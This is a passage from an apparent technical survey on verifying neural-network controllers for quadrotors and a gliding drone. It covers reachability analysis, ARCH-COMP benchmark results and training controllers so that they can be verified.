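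Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the semidefinite program with linear programs. Their method, Reach-LP, bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the state. Combining these bounds with the linear equations of motion gives a linear limit on each position and velocity after the next step. A linear function over a box always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the maximum is quick to find.

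They compared the two methods on a *double integrator*, which is essentially one axis of the quadrotor, with one position and one velocity. The error in the table is the amount by which the area of the computed set exceeds that of the smallest box around a sample of simulated flights, divided by the area of the box. An error of 0 would mean equal areas, and an error of 206 means the computed set is 207 times as large.

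| Method | Pieces of the starting box | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1 | 20.31 seconds | 206 |
| Semidefinite program | 16 | 347.14 seconds | 19.35 |
| Linear program | 1 | 0.63 seconds | 848 |
| Linear program | 16 | 9.87 seconds | 19.87 |

Without splitting, the linear method was 32 times faster but its set was four times too large even by the standard of the other method, and it failed to verify the flight. Splitting the starting box into 16 pieces made it 16 times slower and reduced the error by a factor of 43. It was then both faster and tighter than the semidefinite program without splitting. Once both methods used 16 pieces, their sets were almost equally tight, so in this example splitting mattered more than the choice of method. (Everett and colleagues used the semidefinite program only with straight-sided sets, although it can also produce ellipsoids.)

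The runtime gap between the semidefinite and linear methods grows with network depth. With ten hidden layers of five units each, the semidefinite method took more than 800 seconds, while the linear method took less than 0.75 seconds.

For the quadrotor, Everett and colleagues trained their own network of the same shape. They added sensor errors of up to 0.001 and random disturbances of up to 0.005 in every variable, which the earlier method couldn't handle. Computing the reachable sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 4.89 seconds. They didn't compare these sets with a goal or a hazard, so the result bounds the drone's possible states but doesn't show whether it is safe.

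The times of 4.89 seconds and seven and a half hours do not show that the linear method is thousands of times faster than Verisig.

| Study | Starting region | Horizon | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | 10 × 10 cm, fixed height, at rest | 6 seconds | safe | 7.5 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5 × 2.5 cm, fixed height, at rest | 6 seconds | safe | 13.1 seconds |
| Hu and colleagues | ellipsoid, ±5 cm and ±1 cm/s | 1 second | goal reached, position limits kept | not reported |
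| Everett and colleagues | shown only in a plot of x and y | 1.2 seconds | bounds only | 4.89 seconds |

The horizons differ by a factor of up to six, and the starting regions have different numbers of dimensions. The networks are also of different types, and only the one with fixed commands requires the verifier to follow thousands of separate paths.

### Splitting only the variables that matter

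Ivanov and colleagues needed 4² = 16 boxes because their starting region had width in only two variables. If the region had width in all six variables and were cut into four along each, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 boxes. At Verisig's average of 28 minutes per box, the proof would take 80 days. Even at 13.1 seconds per box, it would take 15 hours.

Many of these cuts would achieve very little. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use a bound that shows why. They first compute a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how strongly a difference between two states can affect the result, for example the drone's x position one step later. For every state in a box,

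result ≤ result at the centre + L × half the diagonal of the box

The last term is the uncertainty that splitting has to reduce. The smallest box around Hu and colleagues' ellipsoid is 0.1 metres wide in each position and 0.02 m/s in each velocity. Its half-diagonal, with metres and metres per second treated as plain numbers, is

½ · √(3 · 0.1² + 3 · 0.02²) = 0.088

Halving different variables has very different effects:

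| Variables halved | Boxes | Half-diagonal of each box |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.088 |
| three velocities | 8 | 0.087 |
| three positions | 8 | 0.047 |
| all six | 64 | 0.044 |

Splitting only the positions gives nearly the same accuracy as splitting all six variables, with an eighth of the boxes. Splitting only the velocities takes as many boxes as splitting only the positions but barely improves accuracy.

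ReachLipBnB therefore always cuts a box along its longest edge. In this example, it would halve each position three times before cutting any velocity. That makes at most 8³ = 512 boxes, whereas a uniform grid with eight pieces per variable has 262,144. The longest edge is only a rough guide, though, because narrow ranges of velocity become more important over a long horizon. An uncertainty of 1 centimetre per second shifts an uncorrected drone by 1 centimetre in one second but by 6 centimetres in six.

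The method also avoids cutting most of the boxes by using a kind of search called *branch and bound*. Suppose we want to know how far the drone can get in the x direction. If the centre of one box leads to x = 4.40, the maximum is at least 4.40. Another box, whose centre leads to 4.30 with an uncertainty of 0.05, can't get beyond 4.35, so the search discards it. The search then cuts the box with the highest upper limit, and repeats this until that limit is as close as required to the largest value found. The process always ends, because the uncertainty shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

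### Shapes that follow the flight

Splitting doesn't help if the shape used for the reachable set fits badly. When a group of drones flies for a second, the faster ones get farther. On a plot of position against velocity, the group therefore forms a slanted strip, and an upright rectangle around it is mostly empty. The next step must start from the whole rectangle, including the states that never occur.

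Entesari and colleagues rotate the rectangle to fit the states at each step. They simulate some flights, find the directions in which the states vary most, and align the edges with these directions. The simulations determine only the orientation. The method then calculates how far the rectangle has to extend, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which flights were simulated.

In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) went further and removed the need to start each step from the previous over-approximation. They use the fact that any number equals its positive part minus its negative part, so a network can carry the drone's state through its layers alongside the command:

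s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

The hidden units apply ReLU, which gives the positive part of a number, so carrying a state variable through a hidden layer takes two units, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Six state variables therefore add 12 units to each hidden layer. One step of the closed loop then becomes an ordinary network, and ten steps become ten copies in a row. For the network of Hu and colleagues, the ten copies would have 20 hidden layers of 44 units.

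Branch and bound can then search the original starting box for the state that leads to the most extreme position after ten steps. Errors no longer accumulate from one enclosing shape to the next. Every point tested is a possible starting state, so one that breaks the requirement is a real counterexample in the model, whereas with step-by-step boxes it may be a state the drone never reaches. However, the network gets deeper with every step, which makes its output harder to bound.

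The enclosing shapes are *polytopes*, solids with flat faces. The method calculates the directions of the faces from the network's weights, so no one has to choose them in advance, and they can change at every step.

### Working backwards from the wall

All these methods start from a chosen region and follow the flight forwards. *Backward reachability* starts from the hazard set and looks for the states that lead into it, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. Hu and colleagues planned to extend their method to backward analysis, and Entesari and Fazlyab cite a 2022 framework by Rober and colleagues that uses it to verify systems controlled by neural networks.

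The limit at x = 5 in Hu and colleagues' problem shows how such a calculation works. With a maximum tilt of 20 degrees, the drone can brake or accelerate at up to 3.57 m/s². If it approaches the limit at 1 m/s, it covers between 8.2 and 11.8 centimetres in the next step of 0.1 seconds, depending on the command:

- At less than 8.2 centimetres from the limit, it crosses whatever the network does.
- At more than 11.8 centimetres, it can't cross during this step.
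- In between, the outcome depends on the network.

The verifier has to examine the network only in the strip in between, as with the critical states of Genin and colleagues. It removes the states where it can prove that the drone brakes hard enough. It then adds the remaining states to the hazard set and moves the calculation back another step.

The same model shows which crashes no controller could prevent. At 1 m/s, the drone needs 1²/(2 × 3.57) = 0.14 metres to stop, so at this speed only states in the last 14 centimetres before the limit are unavoidable unsafe states. In the starting ellipsoid, the drone is at least 25 centimetres from the limit and flies at no more than 0.96 m/s, so it can stop within 13 centimetres. If it crossed the limit from there, the cause would be the network's control, not a lack of room to stop.

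A backward calculation covers every starting state at once, whereas a forward one has to be repeated for each new region. But the strip is narrow only in x, and the network's pitch command depends on all six inputs, so a backward calculation has to check the strip for every y, height and combination of velocities the model allows. A forward calculation checks only the values that occur near the flight.

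## The twelve-variable quadrotor in the ARCH-COMP competition

Verifying a neural network on the full twelve-variable quadrotor model is one of the standard problems in ARCH-COMP, the annual competition that also tested tools on VerticalCAS. One of its categories is for neural networks that control a moving system. (A separate competition, VNN-COMP, is for checking networks on their own.)

The 2026 edition of this category had four tools and twelve problems. For each problem, the organisers publish the equations of motion, a trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement. Developers choose their tool's settings for each problem, and all the tools run on the same server, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Sasaki and colleagues emphasise that the aim is to show what current tools can do, not to rank them.

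### A target band instead of an obstacle

The state has the usual twelve variables for position, velocity, orientation and turning rates. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds it outputs three commands, which enter the equations of motion as the thrust beyond what the drone needs to hover, the roll torque and the pitch torque. The yaw torque is always zero.

At the start, each position coordinate lies between −0.4 and 0.4 metres and each velocity between −0.4 and 0.4 metres per second. The angles and turning rates start at zero. The altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within 5 seconds, or 50 control periods.

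In this benchmark, the drone fails if it misses a target altitude band. The model has no obstacles or ground, so the drone can't collide with anything and can start 40 centimetres below altitude zero. The requirement also doesn't limit how far the drone tilts or drifts sideways. A drone that drifts 3 metres east and settles at an altitude of 1 metre passes, even if there would be a building there in reality.

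The drone can reach the band from every starting state. In the hardest case, it starts at −0.4 metres, sinking at 0.4 m/s. If it accelerates upwards at 0.4 m/s² for three seconds and then slows at the same rate for two, it comes to rest at exactly 1 metre. That acceleration is only 4% of gravity, so if the drone missed the band, the network would be the cause.

### One control period

A reachability tool works through each control period in three steps:

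1. **Enclose the network's outputs.** The tool takes the set of possible states at the start of the period and computes a set that contains every command the network might give in them.
2. **Enclose the motion.** The drone holds each command for 0.1 seconds. The tool applies the equations of motion to all the states and commands at once, and computes a set that contains every state the drone can be in during this time.
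3. **Pass the set on.** The set at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next one.

After 50 periods, the requirement holds if the whole range of computed altitudes lies inside the band.

Holding the command constant between updates can change the verdict. One of the four tools, immrax, instead assumes that the network reacts continuously. In a pendulum problem where the network normally updates its command every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that the pendulum always reaches its target range in time, but immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum, with continuous reaction, arrives too late.

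### How the excess grows over 50 periods

The first and second steps both add states that never occur, and this excess compounds from one period to the next, as it did on the six-variable drone.

The altitude range of the quadrotor is 0.8 metres wide at the start and may be at most 0.12 metres wide at the end. Suppose the network actually narrows the range by 6% in each period, and the tool's enclosure is too wide by a fixed percentage each time. These invented figures give the following widths after 50 periods:

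| Excess added per period | Computed width of the altitude range |
|---|---|
| none | 3.6 cm |
| 2% | 9.8 cm |
| 4% | 26 cm |
| 10% | 4.3 m |

With 2% excess, the proof can still succeed. With 4%, the computed range no longer fits in the band, although the real flights end within 3.6 centimetres of one another. With 10%, the excess is greater than the narrowing, so the computed set keeps growing.

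The excess depends on how wide the set is. The quadrotor's network uses *sigmoid* neurons, which turn an input s into 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped function. Near s = 0, the straight line 0.5 + s/4 approximates this curve well. It is off by 0.0025 at s = 0.5, 0.019 at s = 1 and 0.119 at s = 2, so each doubling of the input range here makes the error more than six times as large. A wide starting region produces large errors in the first few periods, and these widen the sets in every later period. Splitting the region helps because each piece starts with a much smaller error.

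Two other problems in the competition show how quickly the excess can grow. In one, a network balances a pole on a cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 periods. CORA, one of the tools, proved the requirement only after its developers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the problem is difficult because the control steps are so frequent. In the other, one spacecraft docks with another. The simulated flights look stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time".

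### Three ways to describe a set

How much excess a tool adds depends largely on how it describes a set of states. A tool that records only a range for each variable doesn't capture which values occur together. The three tools with results for the quadrotor all avoid this in different ways.

**CORA** uses *polynomial zonotopes*. An ordinary *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. For example, a drone's altitude might be 0.4a and its rate of climb 0.4b, where a and b are factors. If the drone climbs at a constant rate for one second, its altitude becomes 0.4a + 0.4b and its rate of climb stays 0.4b. Because b appears in both, the zonotope preserves the link between climbing faster and being higher. A polynomial zonotope can also contain products and powers of the factors, such as ab or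 a², so it can describe curved shapes that an ordinary zonotope can only enclose with straight edges.

CORA passes this set through the network layer by layer, replacing each neuron's activation function with a simpler function plus an error margin. It can automatically refine these replacements where they are too coarse. Before attempting a proof, it simulates random flights to look for a failure. It checks any failure it finds with reachability analysis, because rounding errors in a simulation could produce a false one.

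**CROWN-Reach** bounds the network's outputs by linear functions of the state, much as Everett and colleagues did for the six-variable drone. It encloses the motion with Taylor models (each a polynomial plus an error interval) and includes the linear bounds in them. This keeps track of which commands go with which states, which the combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow\* that failed on the six-variable drone did not do.

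**JuliaReach** also uses Taylor models for the motion, but it passes ordinary zonotopes through the network, so it has to convert the set between the two forms in every period. A zonotope can't represent a curved set exactly, so these conversions may be one reason the computed set is larger than the true one. The settings also matter, because JuliaReach's quadrotor proof used polynomials that were only linear in the starting state, which left all the curvature in the error interval.

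### The results in 2026

CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. Its proof covers 100% of the starting region.

CROWN-Reach proved the same result in 3,466 seconds, or about 58 minutes. It split each of the three position ranges into eight pieces and the forward velocity range into two, then analysed the resulting 1,024 boxes in parallel. If it kept all 64 processor cores busy, each box took about three and a half minutes on one core, on average.

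CROWN-Reach cut both horizontal ranges into eight pieces and left the vertical velocity range whole. Neither horizontal coordinate appears on the right-hand side of the equations of motion, so horizontal position can affect altitude only through the network's commands. The cuts therefore suggest that the network's response to horizontal position was hard to enclose, although Sasaki and colleagues don't explain the choice.

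JuliaReach couldn't decide the problem for the full starting region, but it proved the requirement for a smaller one, with positions between −0.004 and 0.004 metres and velocities in the same range in metres per second. The smaller region is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so its volume is one trillionth (1/100⁶) of the original. The proof took about 10 seconds. At that rate, covering the full region with boxes of this size would take over 300,000 years. Larger boxes might also have worked, but the results don't include any intermediate sizes.

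The region that JuliaReach left undetermined contains no failures at all, since CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe.

The fourth tool, immrax, lists no result for the quadrotor.

CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on this problem, but this is a poor guide to other problems. On a double-pendulum problem, CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, while CORA reached no verdict. The server may also have put CROWN-Reach at a disadvantage, because the tool can do part of its work on a graphics processor and the server's published specification doesn't list one.

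A problem with twelve variables can still be solved quickly. The competition also includes an airplane with twelve state variables whose network fails its requirement. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each showed this in less than seven seconds, because one flight that breaks the requirement is enough to prove the failure. JuliaReach's counterexample starts with every variable at the top of its range and breaks the requirement within seven control periods.

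### Six variables that start at zero

The proofs for the quadrotor cover the whole starting region, but only six of the twelve variables start with a range of values. The other six each start at a single value, so the region takes up none of the volume of the twelve-dimensional state space.

In practice, this excludes most situations that occur in flight. A drone that is drifting sideways at 0.4 metres per second has usually tilted to reach that speed, or a gust has just pushed it. If it is tilted by even one degree when the network takes over, the proof doesn't apply.

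The proof covers the tilted states that the drone passes through on its way to the band. But six starting values and the time determine each of these states, so together they fill at most a seven-dimensional surface in the twelve-dimensional space. One of the twelve variables, the yaw rate, stays at zero for the whole flight because the drone has no yaw torque and equal moments of inertia for roll and pitch.

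Letting the other six variables start anywhere in a range would make the proof take much longer. Even if CROWN-Reach only had to halve each of those ranges, the number of boxes would rise 64-fold (2⁶), from 1,024 to 65,536. At the same speed per box, the computation would take about two and a half days. Wider ranges of angles would also make the motion harder to enclose, because the equations contain sines, cosines and products of the turning rates.

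The model itself is also idealised. It includes no wind, and the mass of the drone is exactly 1.4 kilograms.

### How the results changed from 2023

The benchmark has had the same equations, starting region and requirement since at least 2023, so changes in the results come from the tools and the computer they ran on. In their report on the 2023 competition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say CORA took 358 seconds, including 5 seconds for the initial simulations. CORA first used linear approximations of all the neurons, which were too coarse for a proof, and succeeded only after refining them.

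The results for the following three years are given by tool below.

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 215 seconds | verified, 30 seconds | verified, 33 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 3,465 seconds | verified, 3,485 seconds | verified, 3,466 seconds |
| JuliaReach | small region only | small region only | small region only |
| NNV | undecided | undecided | did not take part |
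| GoTube | verified with 90% confidence, 7.9 seconds | did not take part | did not take part |

CORA became seven times faster between 2024 and 2025 on the same hardware. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), CORA's developers say they tuned its settings for every problem to balance precision against computing time. This tuning may explain much of the improvement. It also means that someone with a new controller can't expect a proof in 30 seconds at the first attempt.

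CROWN-Reach used the same 1,024 boxes every year, and its runtime varied by less than 1%. JuliaReach's developers rewrote much of its Taylor-model software for 2026, which made it more than three times faster on one problem but didn't change its quadrotor verdict. Faster code doesn't make the computed sets tighter unless the developers use the time they save for more splitting or more precise settings.

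GoTube's time of 7.9 seconds is the shortest for the full problem, but its result is not a proof. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tool solves a series of optimisation problems to find a tube that contains all flights with a chosen level of confidence, here 90%. It doesn't pass errors on from one time step to the next, and it avoids the *wrapping effect*, the excess that arises when a tool encloses a rotated or curved set in a simpler shape at every step. The same year, GoTube verified the pole on the cart with its full starting region, again with 90% confidence.

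### Small networks and no common format

Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks in the competition as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, and the quadrotor's has 192 hidden neurons. Verifiers can handle larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop the repeated interaction between the network and the motion makes verification harder. The organisers have used the same twelve problems since 2024, partly because some remain unsolved, and would like future editions to include larger networks and more complex motion.

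They also chose the problems by consensus among the participants, and warn that the selection may suit some tools better than others.

The competition also has no common format for a complete problem. The networks come in a standard file format, but the equations of motion are typically MATLAB functions and the requirements are in a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues think a shared format would make it easier for new tools to join. It would also remove ambiguities, such as those in the quadrotor problem. The controlled variable there is altitude, but the written requirement uses the word "attitude", which means the drone's orientation. The requirement is also for the drone to reach the band and remain there, with a horizon of 5 seconds, but it sets no deadline for reaching the band.

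## A gliding drone with no predefined unsafe region

The quadrotor in the competition has to reach a fixed band of altitudes, so altitude alone determines whether a flight has failed. A glider following a sloping path through open air has no such band, because the right altitude keeps changing. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify such a glider in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, and first had to decide what to count as unsafe.

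### Steering by shifting weight

The drone's design copies the seed of the Javan cucumber, which has a thin wing and can glide long distances. Swarms of such drones could carry sensors for weather or pollution. The modelled drone is 7 centimetres long, weighs about a third of a gram and has no motor. It steers by moving its centre of mass, which can lie between 18.1% and 19.3% of the drone's length from the middle. This range is less than a millimetre, but it is enough to make the nose drop or rise.

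The model is two-dimensional, and its state has six variables: the speed along the wing, the speed at right angles to it, the rotation rate, the pitch angle, the horizontal position x and the height y. Lift and drag depend on the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the formulas for them change when the wing stalls. The air is still. The intended path is the line y = −x, which descends at 45 degrees.

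The researchers first hand-tuned a conventional *PID controller*, which reacts to the present height error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. They recorded 24 of its commands from each of nine simulated flights and trained a network to imitate these 216 examples. The network reads the six state variables every 0.5 seconds and outputs a position for the centre of mass. It has only 11 hidden neurons, compared with 192 in the quadrotor's network. Its flights were similar to the PID controller's but did not match them perfectly, possibly because its six inputs don't include the accumulated past error.

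### The property and its two substitutes

Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that, from any starting state and for every time t after some time t*,

|x(t) + y(t)| ≤ y*

The sum x + y is zero on the path, positive above it and negative below it. The drone therefore has until t* to reach the path, and from then on its height must stay within y* of the path's height.

Whether a height is a failure depends on the horizontal position. A height of −20 is correct at x = 20 but far off the path at x = 5. Many verifiers accept only a fixed lower and upper limit for each variable, and such limits cannot describe "above the path". The calculation also has no natural stopping time, because how long a real glider stays up depends on air currents. The continuous command makes it harder to specify what the network should do. ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories, so a rule can forbid "clear of conflict"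 when the intruder is close. The glider's command is a position for its centre of mass, and no position is so clearly wrong.

No controller could satisfy the property as written, because a drone that starts far enough from the path can't reach it by a fixed time t*. A usable version would have to limit the starting states.

None of the available tools could check the property directly. CORA can only check a limited time span, and Marabou verifies neural networks without the equations of motion. The researchers therefore used each tool to check a weaker property.

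| | Desired property | Single commands | Whole flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | none available | Marabou | CORA |
| States covered | all | all inputs within the ranges of the training data | a range of starting heights, one value for each other variable |
| Motion | full equations | left out | simplified equations |
| Horizon | unlimited | one command | 20 seconds |
| Requirement | stay within y* of the path | steer towards the path | be within 2 of the path at the end |

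These two checks don't establish the desired property, even together. A network that always steers towards the path may overshoot it in wider and wider swings, and a drone that is close to the path after 20 seconds may have left it again after 25.

Kessler and colleagues give no unit for the positions. The starting heights in the CORA run, 1.43 to 4.29, equal 10 to 30 centimetres divided by the drone's length of 7 centimetres, so one unit may be one drone length. A limit of 2 would then be 14 centimetres.

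### Rules for single commands

The researchers wrote their rules in Vehicle, a language for stating properties of networks, which passes them to Marabou. In these rules, f is the network's output, and 0.187 is the middle of its range:

- If the drone is at least y* above the path, f must be at least 0.187, which pitches the nose down.
- If it is at least y* below the path, f must be at most 0.187, which pitches the nose up.
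- If it is within y* of the path and its nose points about 43 to 45 degrees down, f must lie between 0.184 and 0.19.
- If it is above the path but within y*, moving fast and pitching down quickly, f must be at most 0.187.

The researchers checked the plainly trained network and several others. In *adversarial training*, an algorithm searches near each training example for the input at which the command changes most steeply, and training then penalises this steepness. This should make the network smoother but somewhat less accurate.

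The remaining networks use a method from a companion paper, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), which turns a rule into a penalty to reduce during training. Under a scheme called DL2, the rule f ≥ 0.187 becomes the penalty max(0, 0.187 − f), which is zero whenever the network obeys the rule. Gödel logic is another way to calculate such penalties.

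For the first two rules, the table gives the y* at which each network began to pass. Smaller is better.

| Rule | Plain | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when above the path | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Pitch up when below the path | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Every network tested failed the third rule and passed the fourth, whatever the value of y*. Kessler and colleagues don't report how long these checks took.

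The horizontal positions in the training data only go up to 41.7, so a threshold of 30 or 46 is very large. DL2 and Gödel training had used a threshold of 2. Kessler and colleagues consider the guaranteed region too wide to be useful in practice.

The threshold of 46 and the four thresholds of 42 may not depend on the networks. Marabou checks every combination of inputs within the training ranges, including those for a drone that has flown 41.7 units across without losing any height. If the training flights started no higher than the flights in the CORA run, the greatest possible height above the path is 41.7 + 4.29 = 45.99. If the flights ended near the path, the greatest possible distance below it is about 41.7 − 0.48 = 41.2, since x starts at 0.48 in the data. At thresholds of 46 and 42, there would then be no states left to check, and any network would pass. The fourth rule may have passed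 for the same reason, because it describes behaviour missing from the training data.

The thresholds of 27 and 30 are more informative, because some states still lie beyond them. The three specially trained networks pitch the nose down whenever the drone is that far above the path, at least within the training ranges. But x keeps growing as the drone flies, so every long flight eventually leaves those ranges.

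### Twenty seconds of flight

CORA, which verified the twelve-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, couldn't process the glider's full equations. Its method requires their first and second derivatives, which had more terms than MATLAB supports. The researchers simplified the equations by restricting the pitch angle and ignoring how the drone's rotation changes the angle of the airflow.

Even then, the computed sets grew exponentially after a few steps unless the starting set was small. Kessler and colleagues split the range of starting heights into pieces, followed each piece in steps of 0.01 seconds and combined the results. Some of these computations took more than 8 hours.

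All flights started with a forward speed of 1 and a height between 1.43 and 4.29, with the other four variables at zero. The drone had to be within 2 of the path after 20 seconds (40 commands). CORA verified this for the adversarially trained network but not for the plain one. The plain network's result may be undetermined rather than unsafe.

The proof for the adversarially trained network covers the whole starting range, but only one of the six state variables varies within that range. When several variables varied, the reachable sets again grew explosively. The quadrotor proof allowed ranges in six variables, so the number of state variables can't explain the difference. Kessler and colleagues attribute it to the large number of nonlinear terms in the glider's equations.

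### Did robustness help?

In the CORA run, the adversarially trained network passed a check that the plain one did not, although both had the same structure and training data. A smoother network is easier to enclose tightly, so CORA may have added fewer states that never occur. Alternatively, the adversarially trained network may have flown better. Kessler and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks may have imitated the PID controller with different accuracy, and suggest comparing networks that are equally accurate. With only one network of each kind and no separate runtimes, the experiment can't show whether robustness itself made the proof easier.

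They also measured robustness around each training example. Marabou checked whether a change of up to ε in the inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, could change the command by more than L*/ε. These are the most informative results:

| ε | Allowed change in command (L*/ε) | Plain network passes | Adversarial network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
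| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |

Small differences between these percentages mean little. With the same allowed change, the plain network can't have a higher percentage at ε = 0.001 than at 0.0001 if both runs covered the same examples and every check finished. The timeouts are better evidence that training affects verification time. At ε = 0.01, both networks passed every check when the allowed change was 1, but when the limit was stricter, Marabou completed enough checks only for the adversarially trained network.

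Flinkow and colleagues show that making a controller more robust can make it much less accurate. They trained a larger network for the same glider, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and set a limit on how steeply its command could change. They then searched for the worst input near each test example. The network trained without the limit exceeded it every time, while the best network trained to respect it did so in 93.75% of cases. However, the typical error in that network's commands rose sixfold, to about 18% of the range of the centre of mass. The reported success rates are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that only 64 examples were tested, and none of the results proves that a network always stays within the limit.

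### How wide should the band be?

Kessler and colleagues list the real dangers as drones colliding with one another, entering unsafe airspace or landing in an endangered ecosystem. Distance from the path is only a proxy for these. If the nearest forbidden airspace is 20 units away and the limit is 2, a drone that drifts 3 units off its path counts as unsafe although nothing is in danger, and engineers may spend hours of computation and retraining on it. With a limit of 46, a drone could fly straight into the forbidden airspace and still count as safe. With a limit somewhat below 20, a failure would mean that the drone could be near the forbidden airspace, and a proof would mean that it can't enter it.

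Rules for single commands can also produce failures that don't matter. If a drone is far above the path and already diving steeply, it may not need to pitch down further, but the first rule still requires it to.

For a straight path, a change of variables would bring back a fixed unsafe region. The forces in the model don't depend on where the drone is, so the deviation d = x + y can replace the two positions. With u and w for the speeds along and across the wing and θ for the pitch angle, it changes at the rate

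d′ = u · (cos θ + sin θ) + w · (cos θ − sin θ)

The unsafe states are then those with |d| > y*, and the state no longer drifts out of the checked range as the flight goes on. The network would also have to take d as input, as Verisig's quadrotor network takes its position relative to a moving point. The glider's network takes x and y as separate inputs, so its command can vary along the path even when the deviation stays the same.

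### Proofs without a time limit

A step-by-step calculation can cover unlimited time only if a later set of states fits inside an earlier one, because no new states can then follow. This is impossible while x keeps growing. The alternative is to prove that every safe state leads to another safe state.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, did this for a car in a crosswind. In each step, the wind can shift by up to 1 unit and the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25. The network sees the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Marabou can check the following rule for the network alone, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25:

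|c + 2 · (current reading) − (previous reading)| < 1.25

Combining this rule with the equations of motion cancels out the old position and velocity. The car's next position then depends only on the latest shift in the wind (at most 1), the network's deviation from the ideal command (less than 1.25) and the sensor errors (at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75). These add up to less than 3, so the car is less than 3 units from the centre of the road. Its next reading is therefore below 3.25, so the rule applies again in the next step and every step after that.

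Daggitt and colleagues checked the second part of the argument with *interactive theorem provers*, programs that verify mathematical proofs written by people. They also proved that a medical device with a neural network never raises a drug's concentration above a safe limit, even though the concentration changes continuously between doses. The theorem provers do not check Marabou's result about the network, so the proofs still depend on that result being correct.

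A similar proof for the glider would need a rule for the network that guarantees the drone stays near the path. The four rules above don't guarantee this, and Kessler and colleagues note that existing tools for unlimited-time proofs can't handle motion as complex as the glider's.

The researchers mostly propose improvements to the tools. CORA could approximate the derivatives numerically instead of working out long formulas, although this is difficult for whole sets of states. It could also support input scaling, which they had to build into the network as extra layers. Marabou could compare two outputs of the same network directly, so users wouldn't have to join two copies of it. The researchers would also like verification competitions to include problems like the glider.

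## Training a quadrotor controller so that it can be verified

Kessler and colleagues tried to verify their glider's networks after training them, but the guarantees were too weak to be useful. The tools in the ARCH-COMP competition also verify networks that are already trained. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) instead put the verifier inside the training loop, so that the network learns to fly in a way the verifier can prove safe.

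### The drone and its neural model

Their main example is a two-dimensional quadrotor, which moves sideways and vertically and tilts in the same plane. Its state has six variables: the sideways position x, the height y, the tilt θ and the rate at which each of them changes. The network sets two thrusts, u₀ and u₁, every 0.02 seconds:

x″ = −sin θ · (u₀ + u₁) / m

y″ = cos θ · (u₀ + u₁) / m − g

θ″ = (l / I) · (u₀ − u₁)

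Here m is the mass (0.486 kg), l the length and I the moment of inertia. The hazard set contains every state in which the drone tilts by more than 60 degrees, drops below a height of −0.2 metres or touches one of five obstacles. The drone must reach a goal at x = 0.6 and y = 0.6.

At the start, x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, and each of the other five variables lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The drone can start anywhere in a strip 1 metre wide and 20 centimetres high. It may also be tilted by up to 6 degrees and already moving, whereas the competition's quadrotor always starts level.

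For verification, Wu and colleagues replaced these equations with a second neural network, which has two layers of six hidden units and predicts the drone's next state from its current state and command. They joined this motion model to the controller to form one network, and k copies of that network represent k steps of flight, as in the method of Entesari and Fazlyab. The verifier α,β-CROWN then computes a box around the states the drone can reach after k steps.

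### From a failed proof to a better controller

The bounds from α,β-CROWN are differentiable, which means that the training software can calculate how a small change in each of the controller's weights would move them. Wu and colleagues use this to penalise any overlap between the computed box and the hazard set. If the drone must stay out of the positions between a and b, and its computed position lies between x_low and x_high, the penalty is

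max(x_high − a, 0) · max(b − x_low, 0)

Suppose an obstacle extends from 0.60 to 0.70 metres and the computed range is 0.50 to 0.62. The penalty is (0.62 − 0.60) × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.004. If training lowers the top of the range to 0.59, the penalty is zero and the proof succeeds. Training can do this by steering the drone farther from the obstacle or by making the network's response easier to bound tightly.

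The whole method has five steps:

1. **Start with a trained controller.** An existing reinforcement-learning method produces a controller that already flies fairly safely. The software divides the starting region into cells, cutting first along the variables that matter most for safety, such as position and tilt.
2. **Lengthen the horizon in stages.** In stage k, the verifier bounds the states after k steps, and the controller trains on the cells whose boxes overlap the hazard set. Training combines the usual loss with the overlap penalty. The next stage begins when no overlap is left or after a fixed number of attempts.
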